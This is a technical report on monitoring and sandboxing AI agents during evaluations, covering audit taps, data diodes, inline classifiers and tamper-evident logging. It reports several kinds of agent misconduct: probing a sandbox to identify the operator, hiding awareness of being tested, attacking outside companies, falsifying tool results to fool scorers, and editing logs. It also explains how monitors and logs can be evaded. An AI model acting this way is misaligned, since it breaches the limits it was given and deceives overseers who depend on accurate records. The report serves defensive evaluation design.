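Sealing may also make a test easier to recognise. The agent that worked out AISI's name from inside a sandbox was an open-source program called OpenClaw. AISI had at first blocked all of the agent's outside connections except those to language models. The agent also identified the cloud provider, the hardware and how AISI routed requests to the models. Staff hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. It inferred that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from how AISI had deployed it and what it knew of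 AISI's work. Staff had asked it to investigate, so the study shows what an agent can find out, not how often agents try.

Recent models often suspect, without being asked, that they are being tested, but they do not always disclose it. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model's figures were 72 and 11 per cent.

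A tester cannot simply correct a score for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because that suspicion can change behaviour in either direction. OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use, which the company found somewhat surprising. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at between 10 and 37 percentage points across the six models.

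The gap seems to be partly explained by what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 23 per cent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the real cases only roughly matched the test cases.

Other models may behave better because they recognise a test. In tests after AISI's incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's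 choices in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it built simulated versions of the summer's hacking incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake, so their results cannot show whether they would have avoided such actions on the real internet.

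Live access does not reliably solve this problem, since Mythos 5 and the research model reached the real internet and still concluded that it was simulated. Anthropic suspects that training contributed, because many of its training environments are simulated, which may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure. The main reason to allow live access in a cyber test is therefore that an agent might need online tools and information, though an offline copy can supply many of these. For behavioural tests, OpenAI recommends making environments more realistic with each generation of models and continually checking the results against behaviour in real use.

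## Read-only monitoring and one-way audit taps

AISI took days to notice what its agents were doing to outsiders, and Anthropic took months. Better monitoring might have exposed the problems sooner. But a monitor needs some connection to the test, and an agent may be able to use that connection to get out of the sandbox, for example if the monitoring software holds a password for other machines or a log server accepts messages from the sandbox.

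An audit tap is a device or program that copies activity to an observer without taking part in it. People often call such monitoring "passive", a word that can refer to any of three properties. A monitor is read-only if the observer lacks permission to change anything. It is out-of-band if the copy travels by a separate path from the test's own traffic. It is one-way if the hardware cannot carry a reply. A monitor can have any one of these without the other two:

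| Monitor | Read-only | Out-of-band | One-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account that can view the sandbox's logs over the test's own network | Yes | No | No |
| An administrator's console with its own cable, which can also restart machines | No | Yes | No |
| A program with full control of the sandbox machine, whose reports leave with the test results on a single one-way fibre | No | No | Yes |

The read-only account depends on software to enforce its permissions, and an agent that floods the test's network can delay what the observer sees. The console keeps working when the test's network is busy, but anyone who steals its password can change the test. In the third case, nothing can come back along the fibre, but an agent that took over the monitoring program would control the whole machine and could send false reports.

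*VIRP* (2026), a draft protocol for recording the state of devices, uses a read-only channel for observations and a separate channel for change requests. The system must authorise each change before it happens. This limits what a mistaken observer can do, but the observing software still communicates with the devices in both directions.

### How taps and data diodes work

A fibre-optic cable carries data as pulses of light. A passive tap is a glass splitter that sends most of the light on to its destination and the rest to the observer. The tap has no power supply or software, so the test's traffic keeps flowing if the observer's equipment fails, and an agent has nothing to log in to. Most links use one fibre for each direction, and each fibre needs its own splitter.

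Many network switches can also copy traffic to a spare port. This costs less than a tap, but a busy switch may drop some of the copies, and an agent that controlled the switch could turn off the copying.

Even a passive tap has a small effect on the link. A splitter that diverts 10 per cent of the light weakens the live signal by

−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels

Diverting 5 per cent of the light weakens the signal by only about 0.22 decibels but gives the observer half as much light as diverting 10 per cent, so the observer needs a more sensitive receiver. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, uses measurements from Meta's data centres to argue that a loss of about half a decibel would measurably increase link failures across a large fleet, because some links already receive barely enough light. Copper cables are harder to tap because equipment in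 the path of the traffic has to read the electrical signal and send it out again.

Light can pass through a splitter in either direction, so a transmitter on the observer's branch could send a signal back into the live link. To make the tap one-way, engineers leave the transmitter out or add an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction.

A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In its simplest form, a single fibre runs from a computer that has only a transmitter to a computer that has only a receiver, so changing the software at either end cannot reverse it. Engineers must disable the safety feature that normally shuts down a link when no signal comes back. Some products sold as data diodes enforce the direction in software, so a software flaw could open a return path.

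The direction a diode should point depends on what it protects. One pointing into a classified network lets documents in and keeps secrets from leaving, while one pointing out of a power station lets engineers watch the plant from elsewhere and keeps attackers away from its controls. For a sandbox, the diode points from the test to the observer. The agent cannot use it to log in to the observer's machines or learn whether its behaviour has raised an alarm, and an intruder on the observer's network cannot use it to interfere with the test. A tester can combine the two devices, using a tap to make the copy and a diode to carry it to the recorder.

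### Sending records without a reply

On an ordinary network connection, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender resends anything that went missing and slows down if the receiver falls behind. None of this works across a diode, because the receiver cannot reply. Many common protocols will not start without a reply, so a program on the sending side has to supply the expected responses, and another on the receiving side has to reconstruct the data.

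The sender can make up for the missing acknowledgements by sending everything several times. Suppose the link loses 1 packet in 1,000, and each loss is independent. If the sender transmits every packet three times, the chance of losing all three copies is

0.001³ = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. A record of a million packets sent once would be missing about 1,000 of them. Sent three times, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing even one, at the price of three times the traffic.

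Real losses are often not independent. If the receiving computer restarts, it misses every copy sent during the restart, so the sender should spread the copies out over time. Spreading them out does not help if the observer's disk fills up. The sender gets no warning, so the test continues unrecorded.

Sequence numbers at least show the observer that something is missing. If packet 1,043 arrives straight after packet 1,041, then packet 1,042 is lost, but the observer cannot ask for it again. If the stream stops completely, no later number arrives to expose the gap. The sender therefore also needs to transmit a numbered signal at regular intervals, even when nothing is happening. Someone could retrieve the lost packet from a copy on the sandbox's side, but an agent might have altered that copy. (Ways of detecting such changes are a separate matter from getting the record across.)

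*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) introduced a compromise that the US Naval Research Laboratory developed for military networks. The pump is a device that sits between a less secret network, which sends messages, and a more secret one, which receives them. It stores each message, acknowledges it to the sender and passes it on to the receiver, which sends its own acknowledgement to the pump. The sender can therefore repeat lost messages, but nothing the receiver writes reaches the sender.

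The timing of the acknowledgements could still carry information. If the receiver could make each one arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds, it could use the pattern to send nearly 700 bits a second. Acknowledging at fixed intervals would prevent this, but the interval would have to be long enough for the receiver's slowest moments. The pump instead adds a random delay whose average follows the receiver's recent speed, so the sender slows down when the receiver is busy. Individual delays reveal little, but a small covert channel remains.

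In a sandbox, the test runs on the sending network and the observer uses the receiving network. A pump suits tests where a gap in the record would be a serious problem and a very slow return path is acceptable. If the agent must learn nothing from the observer, a diode is more suitable. A pump also adds its software to the trusted computing base, while a diode's one-way flow depends only on its parts and wiring.

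### What each vantage point shows

A tap on a network cable shows only what crosses that cable. An observer can also watch the host machine, the harness or the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers the model computes to produce each output. Encryption hides different information at each of these points.

| Vantage point | What it shows | What it misses | What encryption hides |
|---|---|---|---|
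| Network | Which machines communicate, when and how much | Anything that stays inside one machine | Contents, but usually not addresses, times or amounts |
| Host | Programs started, files opened, system calls | The model's reasoning | Little, unless the agent's machine is an enclave |
| Harness | Written reasoning, tool calls and their results | What a program does without reporting it | The contents of files the agent has encrypted |
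| Internal activity | Patterns associated with particular kinds of behaviour | Effects in the sandbox | Nothing, for a detector that runs with the model |

In a sealed test, no traffic should go to public addresses, so a single packet to one is enough to raise an alarm, even if its contents are encrypted. At Irregular, where machines were online by mistake, a tap at the outer edge of the environment could have exposed the error the first time an agent contacted an outside site.

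The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another would have been harder to spot by monitoring the network than by reading the agents' transcripts. The agents were allowed to contact the package service, so a list of connections would have shown an expected destination. The transcripts recorded what the agents wrote and why. Network monitoring also reveals less when a test allows internet access, because most websites encrypt their traffic. Tor hides the final destination as well.

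A tester who needs the contents of encrypted traffic can monitor the host, where programs handle the data before encrypting it. Watching from outside the agent's virtual machine is safer than watching from inside, but the observer sees raw memory and disk contents and has to work out which files and programs they belong to. Another option is a proxy, a program that decrypts the traffic, reads it and encrypts it again. The proxy is not a tap, because it holds the keys and takes part in every connection.

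The model makes every request through the harness, but one request can start a program that runs for hours. The harness records the command and any output it returns, but not the files the program opens or the connections it makes.

Monitoring a model's internal activity requires access to the running model, which an outside tester using an API doesn't have. Internal activity is also harder to interpret with certainty than a network address. A detector is trained to recognize patterns that tend to accompany, say, an attempt to steal data, and it can miss an attempt that produces a different pattern.

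Anthropic asks its outside testers to continuously monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity. The monitor also needs a description of the exercise's scope. In a cyber test, the task may require scanning a server for weaknesses, and only the list of targets shows whether the agent is scanning the right one. Anthropic is also expanding host-level monitoring on its own systems to detect unexpected behaviour as it happens.

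### Taps for checking agreements between states

Researchers have proposed using network taps to check that states are keeping agreements to limit AI development. Two states with such an agreement would each want evidence that the other's data centres were running only permitted work, but neither would want to hand over its model weights or its users' data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a scheme in which tamper-evident taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips or servers. An inspector would compare the samples with what the operator had declared. Both sides would first check the taps for hidden functions. Attaching taps to individual chips would be very difficult, so the scheme also allows taps at the server level or above.

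Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, work out a version for the links between a data centre and the outside world:

1. A device on each link computes a hash of all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the operator submits the matching data to a separate, secure computer cluster.
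4. That cluster checks that the data produces the same hashes, repeats the computation and reports whether it complied with the agreement.

The inspector need not check everything. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

however much traffic there was in total.

The operator also has to be sure that the inspector's device is not passing on secrets. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and failed. Cankaya and colleagues therefore let each side watch the other's equipment instead of relying on a chip that both states trust. The operator puts a passive splitter on the cable that carries the hashes to the inspector, computes the same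 hashes from its own data and checks that nothing else is leaving.

Traffic usually arrives at a data centre encrypted, so Cankaya and colleagues place the device just after the point where the operator decrypts the traffic. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device can hash the encrypted data, and the operator can keep the keys for later checks. This fails with some enclaves, where even the machine's owner can't access the keys.

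Different cables would show an inspector different parts of the work:

| Cables | What they carry | Estimated cost of tapping, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside | Users' requests, the model's answers, administrators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Between computers and storage | Training data, model weights | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between groups of AI chips | Intermediate results of training and of running models | 0.2–1.5% |

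These estimates are Cankaya's. The outside links are cheap to tap because they carry surprisingly little. A group of 256 chips serving a language model might produce 385,000 tokens a second, and with its packaging each token takes up about 250 bytes:

385,000 × 250 = 96 million bytes per second

That is less than 1 gigabit per second. The links from the same group to other groups can carry about 200,000 gigabits per second, so an inspector could record only random samples. Taps between groups would also miss some work. More than 9,000 of Google's chips can operate as one group, which is enough to train a leading model without any intermediate results crossing a tap.

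A tap is useful only if traffic cannot bypass it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that advocates international limits on AI, stresses that taps must intercept all or almost all communication. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, requires guards, access controls and wiring inspections to be in place first. In its design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even encrypted.

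No state has yet used such a system to verify an AI agreement. The closest thing to a trial is laboratory work on single components. *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt by Amodo, an engineering company, to hash all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link, a speed common in AI data centres. Using the faster hash functions, an ordinary 32-core server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with smaller ones. Amodo considers one such server per link impractical for a site with more than 10,000 links and plans to try specialised chips next.

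Stock exchanges have used similar recording devices for years. Cankaya gives the example of the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which installed dozens to capture traders' traffic. The recording hardware therefore works at high speed, but two rival states could not trust the devices as an exchange trusts its own. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a small engineering team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in a verification workshop were planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville) still judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were not ready to deploy.

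### Observing and blocking

The device that Cankaya and colleagues call a network tap rewrites parts of each packet's header and changes the timing of packets, because an operator could hide messages in either. It is therefore an inline control, meaning that traffic passes through it and it can change or stop that traffic, whereas a tap only copies traffic and can report it only after it has passed.

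An inline control can block traffic without examining its content. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts taps, which usually examine the content of communication, with bandwidth limits, which respond only to its amount and speed. Anthropic uses bandwidth limits to protect its model weights, but such a limit would let a stolen password through because a password contains so little data.

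Because an inline control is in the path, its failures affect the test. If it crashes, either the test stops or the traffic continues unchecked, and the designers must decide which in advance. Its mistakes matter more too. Suppose a test has 10,000 runs, each with 1,000 tool calls, and a control wrongly blocks 1 harmless call in 100,000:

10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

If every block ends a run, the control would wrongly end about 1 per cent of runs, and the model's score might be too low. A monitor that reads from a tap, with the same error rate, would raise about 100 false alarms without interrupting the runs. Such errors are hard to avoid in a cyber test because permitted hacking can look much like an attempt to escape.

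After the July incidents, Anthropic built an inline control for its own evaluations. A classifier looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining access to the internet. If it finds one, it blocks the tool call before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task also stops the agent from using the refusal to work out what the classifier will accept. Before this, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

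Anthropic uses a modified version during training, designed to avoid giving the model an incentive to hide its misbehavior. If blocking reduces a model's reward whenever the classifier catches it, training may teach the model to avoid being caught while it continues to misbehave.

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and flag anything suspicious. Automated investigators, which use more computing power, then examine the model's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the investigation points to a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within a set time that the alarm is false.

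This system can interrupt a run, but less directly than Anthropic's. Its detectors work while the model is producing output, but people decide whether to pause the run, and an agent can complete many actions before they pause it. A false alarm is therefore less likely to ruin a run, but the system offers weaker protection against an action that does its damage within seconds.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, although the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a test that needs 100 GPUs to run the model would need roughly another 20 to monitor it. Investigating everything closely would take more computing power, so detectors that use less run first, but the investigators never receive the cases that the detectors miss. If the detectors catch 90 per cent of serious cases and the investigators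 recognise 90 per cent of those, the system catches 81 per cent.

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and its staff's use of new models. It now requires the new system for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

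A tap is still worth having alongside an inline control. An agent that took over the harness might be able to disable a classifier running there, but a tap on a separate cable would keep recording.

### A misleading record on a one-way link

Suppose an agent in a cyber test contacts a real company. A tap copies the traffic, and a diode carries the copy and the transcript intact to the observer's network. An AI model there reads both and decides whether to alert a person. The transcript includes the agent's explanation that the company is part of the exercise. The model accepts this explanation and does not alert anyone.

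The diode kept the agent out of the observer's machines, but it transmitted the agent's explanation along with the evidence. The agent may not have been lying. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same assumption about a real company, and a reader who followed its reasoning could have made it too. A person could be misled in the same way, especially after reading hundreds of transcripts in which similar explanations were true. Anthropic has seen a deliberately misaligned test model repeatedly try to get around monitoring, and it has also seen human reviewers wrongly dismiss accurate warnings.

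The harm is greater if the AI reader can do more than give an opinion. Suppose it can also send email or run commands on a machine with internet access:

sandbox → diode → AI reader → internet

If the reader has tools, text that the agent wrote could lead it to act on the outside world, even though nothing travelled back through the diode. This is another case of transitive access, through a reader that the tester added for safety. Removing the reader's tools prevents this, but the agent's text can still mislead the reader into giving the wrong verdict.

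Testers can reduce that risk by checking the agent's account against records it did not write. In this example, the tap recorded the company's network address. A simple program could compare that address with the list of permitted targets and alert a person if it is not on the list, regardless of the transcript. Such a program would not detect an agent misusing a permitted address, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service, so someone still has to read what the agents wrote to catch those cases.

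## Logs that show whether they have been altered

Anyone who reads a transcript to find out what an agent did is relying on four properties of the record.

| Property | Meaning | How a record can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic at capture | The entry was true when the recorder wrote it | A command deletes a file, but the recorder receives a message that the command failed |
| Unaltered since | Nobody has changed the entry afterwards | An administrator edits it a week later |
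| Complete | Every event that should have an entry has one | A restart wipes the last ten minutes |
| Readable | A reviewer can open the record and understand it | It is millions of words long, or someone has lost the key to it |

Cryptography can reveal changes made to log entries after they were written, and some kinds of gaps in the log. It cannot ensure that an entry is true, because anyone can hash a false entry as easily as a true one. It also does not make the log readable.

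### False results in OpenAI's transcripts

Isolation, one-way monitoring, sealed logs and control over changes all came into question after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk and colleagues reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 of them, a little over 7 per cent. In one case, a command that should have printed one word and then waited appeared to finish at once and print a different word. Every case they found was a small, obvious test like this, and the agents' aim was to fool the scorer.

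The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the researchers found in other ways. But the 7 per cent rate does not apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose most of these transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, where agents were sharing the method.

OpenAI reported that the agents sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs. According to its technical report, no attempt OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Whether this contradicts the investigators depends on which records each report refers to.

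| Record | What the reports establish |
|---|---|
| Log files inside the agent's container | Agents often edited them, which had no effect on the transcripts |
| Transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators | More than 7 per cent contain false results, but the investigators found no entry that an agent had changed afterwards |
| Logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read | OpenAI observed no effect on them, but neither report identifies them |

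Agents could change the files in their containers, and many realised that these were not the real record. Neither report found that an agent had rewritten an entry in the real record.

The two reports conflict about false results if OpenAI's graders and monitors read the same transcripts as Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they do not address its claim. They do guess that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like the ones they had. OpenAI did not use one for ExploitGym, so a false result could not have changed a score in that way. OpenAI had commented on a draft of Wijk and colleagues' report, so it probably knew about the 96 transcripts and intended its claim to cover something narrower, such as edits to stored logs.

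*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the investigators proved OpenAI's statement false. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because OpenAI may have meant a different record. Still, OpenAI's statement does not assure readers that a monitor reading the transcripts would have seen what the commands really did.

The recorder received false results, and the transcripts accurately preserved them. The method had limits, since an agent had to take visible steps to set it up and could not see any output that the transcript did not also show. After the setup, though, the agent could disguise which commands it was running.

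Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because resets of the agents' containers had wiped recent entries. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, that figure could easily be five percentage points too high or too low.

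The transcripts were also difficult to read, because many ran to millions of tokens and none included the times of individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The AI model that did most of the reading used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But they could not independently confirm this, or rule out that agents had altered entries without leaving a trace. The techniques below would have made later alterations much easier to check for.

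### A chain of hashes

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later alteration or deletion, but does not prevent either. The simplest kind is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Real hashes are very long numbers, so this simplified example uses two-digit ones. Suppose a log records how many megabytes a sandbox sent in each of five minutes. Each hash is the last two digits of the new entry plus 7 times the previous hash, with 0 as the previous hash for the first entry. An intruder later changes entry 3 from 40 to 4 to hide a large transfer.

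| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 89 | 5 | 89 |
| 3 | 40 | 63 | 4 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 | 49 | 8 | 97 |
| 5 | 3 | 46 | 3 | 82 |

If the intruder changes only the value in entry 3, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, because the calculation now gives 27 instead of 63. If the intruder replaces 63 with 27, entry 4 no longer matches its stored hash, because the calculation now gives 97 instead of 49. Replacing 49 with 97 causes the same mismatch in entry 5, so the intruder has to replace every hash from entry 3 to the end of the log.

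An easier way with the toy rule is to change entry 5 to 67, which brings the final hash back to 46, although entries 3 and 4 still need new hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a value for a good real hash function.

### Keeping the latest hash somewhere else

Anyone can run the hash function, so an intruder who can write to the whole log can quickly replace all the later hashes. The result is the last column of the table, where every link is valid. The only sign of the change is that the final hash is now 82 instead of 46, and a reviewer can notice this only if someone has kept the 46 where the intruder cannot reach it.

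The intruder could also delete entries 4 and 5. The remaining three entries form a valid chain ending in 63, so a reviewer who has never seen a later hash has no reason to suspect that entries are missing. Keeping the number of entries along with the latest hash helps reveal such deletions.

Signing the latest hash does not solve the problem if the signing key is on the same machine, because an intruder who alters the log can sign the new hash too. The log's owner can do the same. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, still requires outsiders to trust the organisation under investigation if that organisation runs the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in its customers' cloud accounts. Amazon provides hashes for checking these logs, but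 they are of limited use to a customer in a dispute with Amazon.

The developer usually keeps the log of a sandboxed test, and may have to use it to show that its model did not attack an outsider. The developer can give the latest hash to an outside tester or a timestamping service, or record it on a public blockchain, without revealing the log itself.

Lodging a hash once a day would let someone rewrite up to a day's entries unnoticed. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of its servers. For a cyber test, lodging a hash once a minute is more sensible and takes few resources.

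The investigators' copy of the message board dated from 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had lodged a hash of the board's contents on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether messages posted up to that date had been altered since.

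### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To show that an entry near the start of a million-entry chain is genuine, someone has to recalculate almost the entire chain. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F:

- C is the hash of A and B.
- G is the hash of D and F.
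- H, the tree head, is the hash of C and G.

A reviewer who has record 3 and a trusted copy of H needs only F and C from the log's operator to check whether record 3 is in the log. The reviewer hashes record 3 to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result is H, the record is in the log. Changing the record would change D, G and H.

Four records need two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since

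2²⁰ = 1,048,576

about 20 hashes prove that an entry is among a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The reviewer does not need to see any of the other entries, which is useful if they come from confidential runs.

The operator must also show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), require both kinds of proof from an untrusted operator and rely on auditors to keep asking for them. Their prototype could record more than 1,750 events a second. A test with 10,000 runs of 1,000 tool calls each would produce 10 million entries, which would take about 95 minutes to record at that rate. Long agent tests take far longer than that to run, so logging speed is not a serious objection.

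A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the developer and the other to a regulator. Each would pass every check against its own tree head. Outside witnesses detect this by collecting tree heads and comparing them. If two witnesses hold different heads for a log of the same length, the operator has shown them different logs.

The best-known use of this approach is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates browsers use to identify websites. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same method to the actions of AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent run, using a Merkle tree and a timestamp from an outside service. It describes its contribution as applying well-established cryptography to whole runs. Neither system lets a reviewer check whether an entry was true when the recorder received it.

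These proofs help only if someone checks them. On 13 July, some of OpenAI's agents began signing messages on their board so that others could tell who had written them. *The agents used better integrity primitives* reports that at least 19 agents posted the keys needed to check signatures, and that 429 of the board's about 63,000 messages were signed. But at least one agent followed a signed message without checking the signature.

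### Erased keys and write-once storage

Witnesses receive hashes at intervals, so an intruder might still rewrite the most recent entries before the next hash goes out. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a way to protect entries as soon as the logging machine writes them. The machine starts with a secret key, k₁, and gives a copy to someone who will check the log later. It uses k₁ to calculate a code for entry 1, hashes k₁ to produce k₂, and erases k₁. It then does the same for each new entry:

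k₁ → k₂ → k₃ → …

An intruder who takes over the machine just before entry 600 finds k₆₀₀. A hash cannot practically be reversed, so the intruder cannot recover k₅₉₉ or forge the codes for the first 599 entries. Cryptographers call this forward integrity. The person who kept k₁ can recalculate every key and check every code.

It does not protect later entries, since the intruder can use k₆₀₀ and the keys that follow to write convincing false ones. Crosby and Wallach note that reviewers may not know when the logging machine became untrustworthy, so they may not know which entries to doubt. The intruder can also delete the most recent entries and stop the log there, so an outside record of the number of entries is again important.

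Anyone with k₁ can forge the whole log. For outsiders to rely on these codes, the developer must not keep a copy of k₁. The machine must also erase its old keys, which a backup or saved copy of a virtual machine could easily preserve.

Write-once storage prevents changes instead of detecting them. The guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(1) Hardware Write-Once Media* gives recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as examples. A USB drive with a write-protection switch does not count, because someone can move the switch back. A hash can show that a log has changed but cannot restore it, so it is useful to keep a write-once copy as well. If someone replaces the disc with one that holds an altered log, that log will not match the lodged hash.

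### The US audit-protection controls

The US standard NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for government computer systems. Its control AU-9 covers the protection of logs and has seven optional additions, called enhancements. FedRAMP is the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, and its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists which enhancements apply to those services. FedRAMP sorts the services into classes, and Class D has the most requirements.

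| Control | Requirement | FedRAMP classes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert staff to any of these | B, C, D | Depends on the methods chosen |
| AU-9(1) | Write logs to write-once media | None | Someone replaces the disc |
| AU-9(2) | Store logs on a physically different system | D | One administrator controls both systems |
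| AU-9(3) | Protect logs and tools with cryptography | D | Whoever holds the key rewrites the log |
| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | C, D | One of those users alters the log |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | None | Both agree to hide something |
| AU-9(6) | Give some privileged users read-only access | None | Other users can still write |
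| AU-9(7) | Store logs on a different operating system | None | The same password opens both |

Storing logs on a different system would be especially useful in a cyber test. According to the older guidance on STIG Viewer, an intruder who takes over the monitored system then doesn't automatically control its logs. The container log files that OpenAI's agents edited had no such separation, but a different mechanism recorded the transcripts, and the edits did not change them.

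An organisation could adopt all of AU-9, including its enhancements, without an outside witness, so these measures work better against intruders and individual members of staff than against the organisation's own management.

AU-9 mainly concerns whether someone has changed a log. Other controls in the same family help ensure that the log is complete. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, and one of its enhancements calls for shutting the system down. In a sandbox, that would mean stopping the agent when recording fails.

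It is harder to ensure that records are authentic when they are captured. The guidance on write-once media explicitly excludes records that the system has not yet written to the log. AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for one, carried out a particular action. A signature can show which program sent a record, but that program may have received false information.

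NIST plans separate versions of its controls for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. These are part of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which had "AI" in its title until October 2026. The only draft listed so far is an outline for predictive AI, so testers who run agents have to adapt the general controls themselves.

### A minimal design for one test

Suppose a developer plans 100 runs of a cyber test and wants outsiders to be able to check the log afterwards. A fairly simple arrangement would provide most of the available protection:

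1. Before the test, the developer sends a list of the planned runs to two outside witnesses that have no stake in the result.
2. The harness sends every tool call and result to a separate logging machine as soon as it has them. A network tap sends its own record there.
3. The logging machine numbers each entry, records the time, adds it to a hash chain and protects it with a key, which the machine then replaces and erases. An outside witness keeps the first key.
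4. Every minute, the machine sends the witnesses the latest hash and the number of entries, even if nothing has happened.
5. Each run ends with a closing entry. A reset or crash adds an entry and never removes one.
6. After the test, staff copy the log to a write-once disc.

A hash chain is enough for one test if an auditor will read the whole log. A Merkle tree would be worth adding if outsiders needed to check individual entries without seeing the rest.

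| Attack or failure | Would the design detect it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits or deletes an old entry | Yes, because the hashes no longer match |
| Someone rebuilds the whole chain | Yes, because the witnesses hold the earlier hashes |
| Someone removes the last hour | Yes, because the witnesses know how many entries there were |
| The developer leaves out an embarrassing run | Yes, if the run was on the list |
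| An intruder takes over the logging machine at noon | Changes to entries from before noon, yes; false entries added later, no |
| The developer does extra runs without listing them | No |
| An agent does something that no recorder captures | No |
| The developer and both witnesses conspire | No |
| An agent makes a command return a false result | Not from the hashes |

Unlisted runs matter because a developer could run the test 300 times and report only the best 100. The log would be complete for every listed run but would not show the other 200. Someone would have to monitor all use of the model to rule this out.

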